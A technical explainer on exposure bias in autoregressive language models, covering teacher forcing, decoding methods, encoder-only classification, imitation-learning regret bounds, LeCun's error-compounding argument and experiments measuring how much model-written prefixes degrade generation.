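# Exposure Bias in Autoregressive Decoding and Why Encoder-Only Classification Avoids It

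## How language models are trained and run, and how an encoder classifies text

A language model is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models behind chatbots write by autoregressive decoding, producing one token at a time and appending it to the input for the next step. Developers usually train such a model on text written by people, but in use the model continues text it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Other language models process a whole text once and return a label from a short fixed list, such as "true" or "false". Researchers have used both kinds to study reasoning, though the two learn to predict different things.

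### Predicting the next token

The tokens on which a model conditions its next prediction form the prefix. For any prefix, a text-generating model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into a probability for a whole sequence, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain:

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

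The rule itself is exact, but older models, which counted word sequences in a corpus, had to cut the prefix down to the last word or two because longer sequences appear too rarely to give reliable counts. Neural networks can condition on much longer prefixes.

Training software adds a start marker before a sentence such as "The cat sat down" and an end marker after it, so that the model also learns when to stop. The probabilities below are invented examples of what a partly trained model might give for this sentence.

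| Prefix | Correct next token | Probability | Loss (negative natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The | cat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The cat | sat | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The cat sat | down | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The cat sat down | end marker | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.0009. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make this product as large as possible across the training text. Since products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with, the software takes logarithms and minimizes a sum:

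$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here the sum is 7.01, or 1.40 per token. Exponentiating this average gives a perplexity of about 4.1, so the average uncertainty of the model's predictions is the same as that of a choice among about four equally likely tokens.

The largest loss, 3.00 of the 7.01, comes from "cat", since many words can follow "The". The correction is also largest there, because training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.95 for "cat" and 0.40 for "down". Only the token in the training sentence counts as correct. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) represents the target as a vector with a one for that token and zeros everywhere else. A high probability for "slept" would not lower the loss in this example, even though "The cat slept" is also a good sentence.

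### Teacher forcing and the causal mask

Every prefix in the table comes from the training sentence. If the model's best guess after "The" is "dog", the next row still begins "The cat". This method, called teacher forcing, trains a model to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens of the training text, never from its own predictions. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Natural Language Generation* use the term as a synonym for maximum-likelihood training.

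The name "teacher forcing" goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. They worked on networks that process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. In a passage that Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* reproduces, they describe replacing a unit's actual output with a "teacher signal" in subsequent computation, whenever such a signal exists. They called the technique frequently used, so they were naming an existing practice. It resembles a multi-part exam in which the teacher marks each part and then gives the student the right answer to use in the next.

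For text, the procedure shifts the sentence by one place. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a short French sentence. For the English sentence "The cat sat down", the input is the start marker followed by the four words, and the target is the four words followed by the end marker. All five prefixes are therefore available before the model predicts anything, so no prediction has to wait for another.

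A recurrent network cannot take full advantage of this, because its state at the fifth step depends on its state at the fourth. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed that dependence with the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. Its central operation is attention. In each layer the network computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position's new vector is the weighted average of the values:

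$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them from growing so large that learning stalls.

With unrestricted attention, a model could not be trained properly on next-token prediction, because the position that must predict "sat" could copy it from the next input position. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. This causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so with five input positions, it leaves 15 of the 25 pairs of positions open. A transformer that works this way throughout is called a decoder-only model. The name comes from the original transformer, a translation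 system in which an encoder processed the source sentence and a decoder wrote the translation.

Teacher forcing and the causal mask together make training parallel. The known words go in at once, the mask hides from each position what it has to predict, and one pass yields all five losses. Vaswani and colleagues compare how many operations must run one after another. The number grows with sequence length in a recurrent layer but stays constant in a self-attention layer. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that this parallelism depends on the prefixes coming from the data. If the model's own outputs are fed back in during training, the steps become sequential again. *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (2022) partly avoids this by processing the whole sequence several times, with each pass taking the previous pass's output as its history, but this requires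 more computation.

### Generating a sentence

When the trained model runs, it extends the prefix with its own outputs, because it has no finished sentence to take prefixes from. *Text Generation*, lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes this as a loop in which the model computes the probabilities for the next token, chooses a token, appends it to the prefix, and repeats. The loop ends when the model produces the end marker or reaches a length limit. A complete sequence generated this way is called a rollout.

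The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate decoding method selects one. Given "The cat", for example, the model might assign 0.40 to "was", 0.30 to "sat", 0.20 to "ran" and 0.10 to "purred".

Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, so it picks "was" (0.40) over "sat" (0.30). Many words fit after "The cat was", so even the most likely one, "asleep", has a probability of only 0.20. "Was asleep" therefore has a probability of 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. "Sat down" has a higher probability, 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, but greedy search can't find it because it discarded "sat" at the first step.

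Beam search keeps several candidate sequences at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps both "was" and "sat", extends each, and keeps the two most probable results, "sat down" at 0.18 and "was asleep" at 0.08. If the end marker has the same probability after both, the search returns "The cat sat down". Beam sizes typically range from three to six, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). Beam search can still miss the most probable sequence. An exhaustive search would find it, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million continuations of just two tokens.

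Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "sat" comes up three times in ten and the same prompt can lead to different sentences. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before the softmax; at 0.5, "was" rises from 0.40 to 0.53 and "purred" falls from 0.10 to 0.03. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy search. Samplers also commonly discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, so with k = 2 only "was" and "sat" remain. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 it keeps "was", "sat" and "ran", and it would keep fewer if one or two tokens held most of the probability.

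Whatever the method, the chosen token becomes part of the prefix. Once sampling has picked "ran", the model predicts every later token from a prefix in which the cat ran.

### Attention in both directions

Without the causal mask, attention is allowed between all 25 pairs of positions, so "cat" can attend to "down" just as "down" can attend to "cat". This is bidirectional attention, and a transformer that uses it throughout is an encoder-only model. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters.

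Such a model needs a different training task, since next-token prediction is trivial for a network that has access to the next token. Devlin and colleagues used masked-word pretraining. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. If the chosen word is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", a mask symbol replaces it in 80% of cases, a random word replaces it in 10%, giving "my dog is apple", for example, and it stays unchanged in the remaining 10%. They used this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in the texts that the model handles later. The mixture made little difference once they had trained the model further on a specific task. On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% with the mask symbol every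 time.

BERT also learned a second task in pretraining. Given two passages, it had to classify the second as either the true continuation of the first or a random passage from elsewhere in the corpus, with each case equally likely. For this task, every input begins with a special classification token that stands for no word but attends to all the other tokens. Its final vector serves as a summary of the input.

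Pretraining on 3.3 billion words took four days on specialized chips. The resulting model can fill in blanks, but it cannot yet assign the labels a researcher wants. To fine-tune it, the researcher adds a classification head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation into scores over a fixed set of labels, and continues training on labeled examples. In Devlin and colleagues' design, the head is a single matrix with one row per label, so two labels add 1,536 weights to the smaller BERT, which uses vectors of 768 numbers. Fine-tuning also updates all the existing parameters, and it took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google AI processor, for any task in the paper.

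A classification head can be added to a decoder-only model as well as to an encoder. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) write that the head is usually placed on the first token in BERT and on the last token in decoder-only models such as GPT-2. Under a causal mask, only the last token can attend to the entire text.

### One logic question, two models

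An example question has two premises, "Every cat is asleep" and "Tom is a cat", and a statement to judge, "Tom is asleep". The answer is "true".

For a BERT-style encoder, the software joins the classification token, the premises, a separator, the statement and another separator into one sequence. If each word and full stop counts as one token, the sequence has 17 tokens. The model represents each token as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token's identity, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the premises or the statement. The sequence then passes through 12 layers. In each layer, every token can use information from all 17, so "Tom" in the statement can use information from "Tom" in the premises, and "cat" in one premise can use information from "cat" in the other. This architecture makes it possible for a trained model to combine the premises as a logician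 would, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

After the last layer, the head multiplies the classification token's vector by its two rows of weights to produce two scores, say 2.1 for "true" and −0.9 for "false". A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Here the difference is 3.0, which gives "true" a probability of about 0.95. If this were a training example labeled "true", the loss would be the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.05. In use, the software reports "true". This is called single-pass classification because the model reads the input once and the label it outputs is not fed back into it.

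A decoder-only model without a classification head gets the same premises and statement as a prompt, followed by a request to answer true or false. It processes the prompt in one pass under the causal mask and then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "True" and "False" are two candidates among tens of thousands, alongside "Yes", "The" and "Tom". If the decoding method picks "True", the model has answered after one step, but scoring the test still requires a rule for extracting a label from free text.

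The model may instead write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer: "Tom is a cat, so Tom is asleep. True." This takes 13 predictions, counting the punctuation and the end marker. The first, "Tom", depends only on the prompt. When the model predicts "True", the prefix also contains the ten tokens it has already written.

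## How teacher forcing leads to exposure bias

When the decoder-only model in the logic example predicts "True", it has generated the preceding ten tokens itself, but teacher forcing trained it only on prefixes that people wrote. The effect of this mismatch depends on how much the model's prefixes differ from human ones and how well the model predicts after unfamiliar prefixes.

### Two distributions of prefixes

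Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the problem for networks that captioned images and parsed sentences. When a network makes an early mistake, it receives that mistake as input for its next prediction. The error can then grow quickly because the network may be in a state it never reached in training.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named the problem in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They defined exposure bias as arising because a model receives only words from the data distribution during training, but receives words from its own distribution during generation. They distinguished this from a second criticism of the same training method, that it optimizes single words while researchers judge whole texts.

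Let $d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of prefixes before step $t$ in human text, and $d^{\,t}_{\theta}$ the corresponding distribution in text generated by a model with parameters $\theta$. Exposure bias is the mismatch between these distributions. Teacher forcing minimizes the expected loss over the first, but the quality of generated text depends on the second.

Part of the mismatch comes from errors in the model's probabilities. Suppose people continue "The cat" with "was" 25% of the time, but the model gives "was" a probability of 40%. Sampling then produces the prefix "The cat was" too often. The decoding method adds to the mismatch. If "was" is the most likely next word, greedy search chooses it every time, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the distribution of generated prefixes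 in terms of both the model and the decoding method.

Small differences multiply with length because the probability of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token of a 20-token passage 1.05 times the probability it should have, it will generate the passage $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, times as often as it should.

The mismatch between training and generation prefixes only does harm if the model predicts worse after prefixes that are common in its own output but rare in human text. One error then makes later errors more likely, and the total number of errors grows beyond the per-step error rate times the length of the output. This is called error accumulation. A model can have exposure bias with little error accumulation.

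Recent work on large language models uses the same definition. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, call the problem a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change although the right response to each input may stay the same. They point out that teacher forcing replaces every wrong prediction with the correct token, and conclude that the model never learns to recover. "Never" is probably too strong, since human text contains some mistakes that their writers then correct, though these may look quite different from a model's mistakes.

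### Label bias and generalization error

Exposure bias is easy to confuse with label bias, which affects the same models. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) traces label bias to the model's design and exposure bias to how it is trained. Label bias arises because a next-token model's probabilities must add up to one at every step. The continuations of a wrong prefix therefore share as much probability as those of a right one, and later words cannot lower the score of an earlier mistake by much.

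Ou's example has three training sentences: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea", the last with a grammatical error. The model conditions only on the previous word and gives unseen word pairs a tiny probability. It assigns the same probability to "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea", because each contains one unseen pair and "tea" always follows both "likes" and "like" in the training data. A model with the same word-pair features that normalizes over whole sentences makes "Alice likes tea" about twice as probable as "Tom like tea". Exposure bias cannot explain the tie, because Ou supplied both test sentences and the model was not continuing its own text.

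Ordinary generalization error is the gap between a model's loss on its training text and its loss on new text from the same source. Both losses use correct prefixes, so a model can have a small gap and still predict badly after prefixes it generated itself.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, accepts that prefixes differ between training and generation but disputes that teacher forcing causes the problem. The chain rule expresses the probability of a human sentence in terms of that sentence's own prefixes, so maximizing likelihood requires using them. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly this way, and the prefixes it sampled would then follow that distribution too. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a failure to generalize under some measure other than likelihood, usually an unstated one.

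Assigning probability to a sentence outside the test set lowers a model's test-set likelihood by the same amount whether the sentence is sensible or garbled. Schmidt's argument is a good reason to ask which measure a proposed remedy improves, but the mismatch between training and generation remains in practice because real models fit their training distribution imperfectly.

### Teacher forcing as behavior cloning

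Researchers had met the same problem earlier in imitation learning, where a system such as a robot learns to choose actions from an expert's example. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. The simplest method, behavior cloning, records what the expert did in each situation and trains a classifier to predict those actions. A good driver seldom lets the car drift toward the ditch, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. A small steering error can therefore take the cloned policy into situations where it has few examples to copy.

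Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with a particular loss. The terms correspond as follows.

| Imitation learning | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State | Prefix |
| Action | Next token |
| Policy | Language model |
| Expert | The human process that produced the training text |
| Moving to the next state | Appending the token |
| Executing the policy | Generating a rollout |

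Behavior cloning adds up the expected loss over the states that the expert visits:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}}\big[\ell(s,\theta)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a state, which for text means a prefix, and $\ell(s,\theta)$ measures how badly the model imitates the expert there. Let $o(w\mid s)$ be the probability that the human process continues $s$ with token $w$, and let $p_\theta(w\mid s)$ be the model's probability. Arora and colleagues choose

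$$\ell(s,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim o(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\log\frac{o(w\mid s)}{p_\theta(w\mid s)}\right]$$

The logarithm of the ratio splits into $\log o(w\mid s)$ and $-\log p_\theta(w\mid s)$. The first term does not depend on $\theta$, so training cannot change it. The second is the ordinary next-token loss. The behavior-cloning loss and the teacher-forcing loss therefore differ only by a constant, and the same parameters minimize both.

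For the loss during generation, Arora and colleagues keep the formula and change only the source of the prefixes:

$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{\theta}}\big[\ell(s,\theta)\big]$$

The expert's loss is zero under the chosen $\ell$, so the model's regret equals this loss. Exposure bias now amounts to replacing $d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}$ with $d^{\,t}_{\theta}$, and results about driving policies trained by imitation apply to text generation.

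### From one error to many

The main result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who proved that the worst-case regret of a cloned policy grows with the square of the number of steps. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's average error per step on the expert's states, and $T$ the number of steps. Arora and colleagues give the range as

$$T\epsilon\;\le\;\text{regret}\;\le\;T^2\epsilon$$

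The upper end follows from bounding the loss caused by the first mistake. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the error rate at step $t$ on the expert's states. The policy stays in those states until its first mistake, so the chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. If each step can add at most 1 to the loss, a first mistake adds at most $T$. The expected loss is therefore at most $T \sum_t \epsilon_t = T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

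Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

For small $\epsilon$, this is close to $T^2\epsilon/2$. The formula follows if each slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip makes them right again.

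The lower end, $T\epsilon$, assumes that the model errs as often after its own prefixes as after human ones, so each step contributes $\epsilon$. A model can fall below this, for instance if its output drifts toward text that is unusually easy to continue. The upper end, $T^2\epsilon$, assumes that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. The log-ratio loss has no maximum, so a model that gives a human continuation almost no probability could exceed $T^2\epsilon$ on that loss.

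An example shows how wide the range is. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens and, while it is on track, has a 1% chance of going off track at each step. Every off-track token counts as an error.

With no way back, the chance of being off track at step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$. This is 1% at the first step and 63% at the hundredth. The expected number of errors is the sum over all steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37.2$$

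Now give each off-track step a 20% chance of returning. If $q_t$ is the chance of being off track at step $t$, then

$$q_{t+1}=0.80\,q_t+0.01\,(1-q_t)$$

This chance levels off at $0.01/0.21$, or 4.8%, and the expected number of errors over 100 steps is about 4.6. A departure now lasts five steps on average.

| Case | Expected errors in 100 steps | In 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No accumulation ($T\epsilon$) | 1 | 2 |
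| 20% chance of returning | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| No recovery | 37.2 | 114.3 |
| Upper bound ($T^2\epsilon$, at most one error per step) | 100 | 200 |

A single prediction with the same 1% error rate has an expected 0.01 errors, and no later step can inherit them.

Doubling the sequence length about doubles the expected errors with recovery and triples them without it. The increase without recovery is less than fourfold because most of the longer sequences have already gone off track. At an error rate of 0.1%, where going off track is still rare, increasing the length from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected errors nearly fourfold, from 4.9 to 18.8.

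A model's teacher-forced loss can be the same whether or not it can recover from its own errors. Suppose a model matches human probabilities when the preceding text is free of errors, except that it gives 1% of its probability at each step to tokens that no person would write there. Its loss on human text rises by 0.01 per token and its perplexity by 1%. Both figures stay the same whether the model recovers and makes 4.6 errors when generating text or fails to recover and makes 37, because human test text never contains the model's errors. Arora and colleagues likewise argue that perplexity captures the average error per step but not how errors accumulate.

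Ross and colleagues proved a bound on regret that depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The regret is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the policy's own states. Teacher forcing does not measure this rate, but their DAgger algorithm trains the policy to reduce it.

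### LeCun's argument

The best-known claim about accumulating errors is simpler than any of this. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, told the audience that autoregressive language models "are doomed". If $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then for an answer of $n$ tokens

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 36.6% of the time. LeCun adds on his slide that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

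Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when the per-token error rate $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. By the same formula, a 10,000-token chain of thought would need an $e$ of about 0.007% to be right half the time. Miranda accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

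Independence is a strong assumption, as LeCun himself said in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). By the chain rule, the formula doesn't need full independence, only a constant chance $e$ of a first error after each error-free prefix. But a constant chance is unlikely, since some questions are harder than others. Suppose the error rate is 2% per token on half of all questions and zero on the rest. The average is still 1%, but 57% of 100-token answers are correct. As answers get longer, the figure falls toward 50% rather than zero.

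The assumption that errors cannot be repaired matters more. In the worked example with a 20% chance of returning, LeCun's formula still gives a 36.6% probability of 100 flawless steps, because recovery comes only after an error. But the probability of being on track at the last step is 95%. Which figure is relevant depends on the task. A single wrong move can lose a chess game, but a chain of thought can contain a mistake, correct it and still end with the right answer.

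A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer in its inner monologue and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that error can only grow, but it doesn't show how often models notice their mistakes, or whether they do so more often than they spoil correct work.

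Miranda proposes to settle the question by experiment, using models paired with a verifier. A proof checker such as Lean can reject an invalid step, and the system then goes back and tries another. If a two-state model with recovery fits the curve of success against length better than $(1-e)^n$ does, then LeCun's formula describes such systems poorly, even though its algebra is correct.

LeCun's argument also has little to do with exposure bias. Up to the first error, the prefix is correct and so resembles the ones in training. After the first error, the answer is wrong under the formula however the model continues. Removing the mismatch between the two prefix distributions would not eliminate $e$. The formula would apply equally to a human writer with a constant chance of making an irreparable error.

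### How the worst case depends on data and model

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound is an upper limit on the damage a given error rate can do. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyzes how good a cloned policy becomes after training on $n$ complete expert sequences, and finds that this depends on the loss function.

The older analysis counts the steps at which the policy and the expert disagree. The average error per step falls roughly as $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. Longer training sequences don't necessarily lower this error, because the steps within a sequence depend on each other. Multiplying it by $T^2$ gives a worst case of about $T^2\log|\Pi|/n$.

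Language models train on the logarithmic loss instead, and its sum over a sequence is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Minimizing it therefore fits the distribution of whole sequences. Foster and colleagues measure the fit by the squared Hellinger distance between the human distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{x}\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

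The sum runs over all possible sequences. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. After training, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, a bound that does not contain $T$.

This limits how much worse generated text can be than human text. On any measure that scores whole sequences from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the human average. For example, if $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 1,000 and there are a million training sequences, $D_H^2$ is at most 0.002 and the shortfall is at most 0.045, regardless of sequence length.

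If the score counts errors at every step, length matters again. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence is at most $D_H^2$, or 0.2% here. Even if the model never recovers, its expected number of errors is at most 0.2 in 100 steps and 0.4 in 200, a limit that grows linearly with length. This is compatible with the $T^2\epsilon$ bound, because a fixed 0.2% limit for the whole sequence rules out an error rate that stays at 1% per step as sequences get longer. Human writers are less predictable. For experts who choose at random among actions, Foster and colleagues prove that a quadratic dependence on length is unavoidable in general, though it becomes linear under a condition similar to recoverability.

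The results also require that every step use the same parameters, as in a transformer, and that one of the available models match the expert exactly. With separate parameters for each step, another factor of $T$ returns. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that regret did not grow with the length of the task. Simplified tests on language generation gave a similar but less clear result.

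The exact-match condition is hard to defend for language, since a network would have to reproduce the distribution of human text perfectly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this condition in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They studied how many times larger the squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution can be for the model that training selects than for the best available model. This ratio, called the approximation factor, grows at least in proportion to $T$ for next-token training with the log loss. Even with unlimited data, training may therefore pick a much worse model when a good one is available.

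A made-up example shows how this can happen. Out of every 1,000 training sequences, 999 record 100 tosses of a fair coin, and one is a rare sequence made of other symbols. Training could produce either of two models. Model A assigns exactly the right probabilities to the coin tosses but almost no probability to the rare sequence. Model B predicts the rare sequence better but gives heads a 54.5% probability on every toss. In the table, extra loss is the model's log loss minus that of the true distribution.

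| | Extra loss, coin sequence | Extra loss, odd sequence | Average extra loss | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Model B | 0.41 | 50 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Training on log loss selects Model B because Model A gives one sequence such a tiny probability that its average loss rises above Model B's. But Model B is nearly 200 times as far from the true distribution in squared Hellinger distance. With 200 tosses and twice the loss on that sequence, Model A's squared distance stays at 0.001 while Model B's rises to 0.37.

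Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether a better method could avoid this. A known statistical estimator keeps the factor constant, but it is impractical to compute. For any objective that adds up separate losses for each token, the factor grows at least linearly with length, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. For a simplified class of models, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the linear factor by any fixed number by using more computation.

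Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reached a different conclusion by changing the measure. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human and the model distribution over whole sequences. This is the average extra loss in the table, by which Model B really is the better choice. The KL divergence obeys an exact chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(o(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

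The right-hand side is the behavior-cloning loss that Arora and colleagues defined. Training and evaluation now use the same measure, so training cannot prefer a model that the measure ranks much lower, apart from errors due to limited data. If the log ratio of human to model probabilities is bounded at every step, the approximation factor is a constant close to one. The dependence on length moves to the estimation error, which is the part that shrinks as the number of training sequences grows. Xu and colleagues compare the two measures for models that share parameters across steps:

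| Measure | Approximation factor | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | Grows in proportion to $T$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
| Joint KL divergence | Constant | $T\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |

They consider the KL result more favorable, because more data can offset a factor of $T$ in the estimation error but not in the approximation error. They call the linear factor in the Hellinger analysis a "metric-induced artifact". That seems too dismissive, because someone who wants typical output to be right has good reason to prefer Model A, and the Hellinger distance reflects that preference.

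The error can also grow with length when the factor is constant, because the KL divergence of even the best available model usually grows. In the worked example, the model's joint KL divergence grows by about 0.01 per token, reaching about 1 after 100 tokens. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to turn KL bounds into guarantees about generated sequences. It limits the drop in any score between 0 and 1 to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.71 here. For a score that is 1 for flawless sequences and 0 for all others, the actual drop is 0.63. At 200 tokens the limit reaches 1, the largest possible drop, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything.

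## How much exposure bias harms generated text

Under the regret bounds, the total error over 500 tokens could be anywhere from 500 to 250,000 times the per-step error rate. Only experiments can show where real models fall in that range. Most compare how a model behaves after prefixes written by people with how it behaves after prefixes it generated itself.

### Swapping human and model prefixes

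If teacher forcing makes a model bad at continuing its own text, the model should write better after a human-written prefix than after one it wrote itself, and the improvement should grow with the length of the prefix. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested this and found only a small improvement that did not grow. The figures below come from an earlier version, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019).

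They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. Each test began with 20 tokens from a real article and a further 20 to 60 tokens that came either from the article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens by plain sampling. Their first metric, EB-M, is a ratio:

$$\text{EB-M}=\frac{\text{score of text written after human prefixes}}{\text{score of text written after model prefixes}}$$

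A ratio of 1 means the source of the prefix makes no difference to the score. The scores were BLEU, which counts the word sequences that generated text shares with reference texts, and several other measures of quality and diversity. All gave ratios of about 1.01 or less.

EB-M has two weaknesses. It doesn't measure whether the new text fits the prefix, and even after a human prefix, all but the first of the 20 new tokens depend partly on the model's own words. The second metric, EB-C, therefore uses only the model's prediction for the first token after the prefix. It is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the true ones after model prefixes, divided by the same average after human prefixes.

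Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so He and colleagues used a 16-layer transformer in place of the human author and trained a 4-layer transformer on the text it generated. The smaller model was a poor copy, with a perplexity of 84 on real articles against 24 for the larger one, so exposure bias had ample opportunity to appear.

| Prefix length | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
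| EB-M (BLEU), model prefixes | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| EB-M (BLEU), shuffled prefixes | 1.059 | 1.070 | 1.082 | 1.093 | 1.102 |
| EB-C, model prefixes | 1.019 | 1.027 | 1.013 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| EB-C, shuffled prefixes | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.869 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

The shuffled rows replace the model's text with human text whose words are in random order. Both metrics rise clearly in these rows, so they can detect a bad prefix, but the model's own prefixes barely change them.

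Human raters also found small differences. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations only 0.02 to 0.04 higher after human prefixes than after the model's. They rated fit with the context 0.11 to 0.13 higher, partly because the model's prefixes were harder to continue in a way that fit. Neither gap grew steadily with length.

The model also recovered from corrupted prefixes. Shuffling the prefix did less harm when the model generated more text before scoring began. Even after a string of random words, it produced text with basic sentence structure. He et al. call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

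They also explain why a large effect would be surprising. Suppose half of all human sentences begin with A and half with B, and a model predicts the next word perfectly after B but is off by 0.4 after A. Its average error after human prefixes is 0.2. If it began 90% of its own sentences with A, its average error would rise to 0.36, and EB-C, the ratio of the two averages, would be 1.8. But a model that predicts better after B has probably trained on more sentences beginning with B, so it should also begin more of its own sentences with B. This argument is convincing for short, common prefixes, but almost every long prefix is unique, and a model's predictions after an unusual prefix depend on how well it generalizes.

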